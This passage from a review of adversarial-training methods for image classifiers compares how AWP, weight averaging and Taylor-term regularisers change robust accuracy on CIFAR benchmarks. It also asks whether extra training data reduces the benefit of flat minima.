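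The method is less reliable on other networks. It added 1.4 points to TRADES on MobileNetV2 but only 0.1 on VGG16, where AWP had added 2 points. It is also sensitive to η. On ResNet-18 with both terms, raising η from 0.05 to 0.4 gave AutoAttack accuracies of 48.4%, 49.7%, 50.3%, 48.9% and 49.6%. Jin and colleagues chose the best of these settings, η = 0.2, for their later experiments. The 1.4-point drop from that setting to the next is larger than most of the gains on the WRN-34-10, which makes those gains less certain.

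Their comparison with weight averaging doesn't show which works better. They cite 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack from another paper and give their own as 50.8%, but the table they refer to lists 50.3%. The two results also come from different training recipes.

A better training recipe can match the robust accuracy achieved with the Taylor terms. Cui and colleagues' KL baseline, which combines AWP with a growing attack budget, reached 30.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Jin and colleagues' best result with the same architecture was about the same, though the baseline's clean accuracy was almost two points lower. The Taylor terms increase training time by 42%, compared with about 8% for AWP, and double memory use.

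### Other losses and regularisers

The next table lists the gains under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10. The weight-averaging gains come from Yang and colleagues' experiments. A dash means that the studies above have no matched comparison for that pair, though other researchers may have tested it.

| Loss | AWP | Weight averaging | Taylor terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | +1.4 | +2.6 | – |
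| TRADES | +3.1 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| TRADES with AWP | already included | – | +1.2 |
| MART | +3.1 | – | – |
| ARoW | – | +2.2 | – |
| IKL and GKL | used, but gain not isolated | – | – |
| PSAL | – | used, but gain not isolated | – |
| DyART | – | used, but gain not isolated | – |
| MAIL, BETA | – | – | – |

AWP helps TRADES more than standard AT, but weight averaging helps standard AT more than TRADES. Flatness alone doesn't predict this. TRADES already finds flatter minima than standard AT, so it should gain less from both regularisers if they helped only by flattening sharp minima.

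ARoW shows how a regulariser can decide a comparison between losses, since its lead over TRADES in robust accuracy disappeared without weight averaging.

PIAT shows a similar interaction. On CIFAR-10, its mixing of old and new weights improved standard AT by about 1.3 points more with the NMSE penalty than without it.

IKL beat KL on CIFAR-100 when both used AWP, so its benefit doesn't just duplicate AWP's. Measuring how much AWP adds to IKL would require an IKL run without AWP, which the available evidence doesn't include.

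PSAL's small lead over TRADES also remains with weight averaging, but it is unclear whether the lead would be larger or smaller without it. DyART's runs with and without averaging differ in training data and architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of averaging.

None of these studies tests sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with these losses under matched conditions. To test it fairly with a robust loss, one would first have to decide whether to apply SAM to the clean loss, as in ordinary training, or to the adversarial loss. Applying it to the adversarial loss would make it very similar to AWP.

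### Does extra data make flatness less useful?

AWP added 3.1 points of robust accuracy to TRADES trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but only 0.5 points to RST, which uses the same loss with extra images. Under PGD-20, the gain was 2.9 points for TRADES and 1.1 for RST. The gain was similarly smaller for RST under two other attacks, including SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The networks and parts of the training recipe also differ, so the extra images may not explain the whole difference.

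Gowal and colleagues' test of weight averaging with standard AT is better controlled because it kept the architecture the same. The regulariser and loss were different, but the gain again shrank with extra images, by about half.

The usual argument for flat minima predicts this. In the earlier one-weight example, suppose more data halves the shift between the training and test losses, from 0.1 to 0.05. Flattening the curve from a = 100 to a = 1 then lowers the test loss by about 0.25 instead of 0.99. Extra images also reduce robust overfitting, and AWP's largest gains come from preventing it.

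AWP still adds 2.5 points after pre-training, despite the extra images. The network sees those images before fine-tuning, but while AWP is active it trains only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and can still overfit them. AWP's gain may depend on how many different images the network sees during adversarial training, rather than how many it has seen in total.

More recent results don't settle the question. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes AWP as a baseline for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. AWP's accuracy under AutoAttack is 51.9% without extra images, 53.3% with 50,000 generated images and 53.8% with 500,000 unlabelled ones. But the paper doesn't state which loss was combined with AWP or give a matching result without AWP. AWP's lead over MART grows slightly with the extra images, from 1.2 points to 1.5, but that comparison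 mixes the effect of AWP with that of the loss.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the figures. In the comparison with generated images, all seven other methods that Luo and colleagues list gain exactly 2.50 points on CIFAR-10 when the network changes from ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10, which is very unlikely for separately trained methods. MART gains only 1.6 points from 500,000 unlabelled images, while in Gowal and colleagues' experiments an extra set of the same size added 6.3 points.

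Cui and colleagues' runs on the largest generated datasets, with 20 and 50 million images, compare KL with IKL. No two of these runs differ only in AWP, so they can't show whether flattening the loss still helps at that scale.
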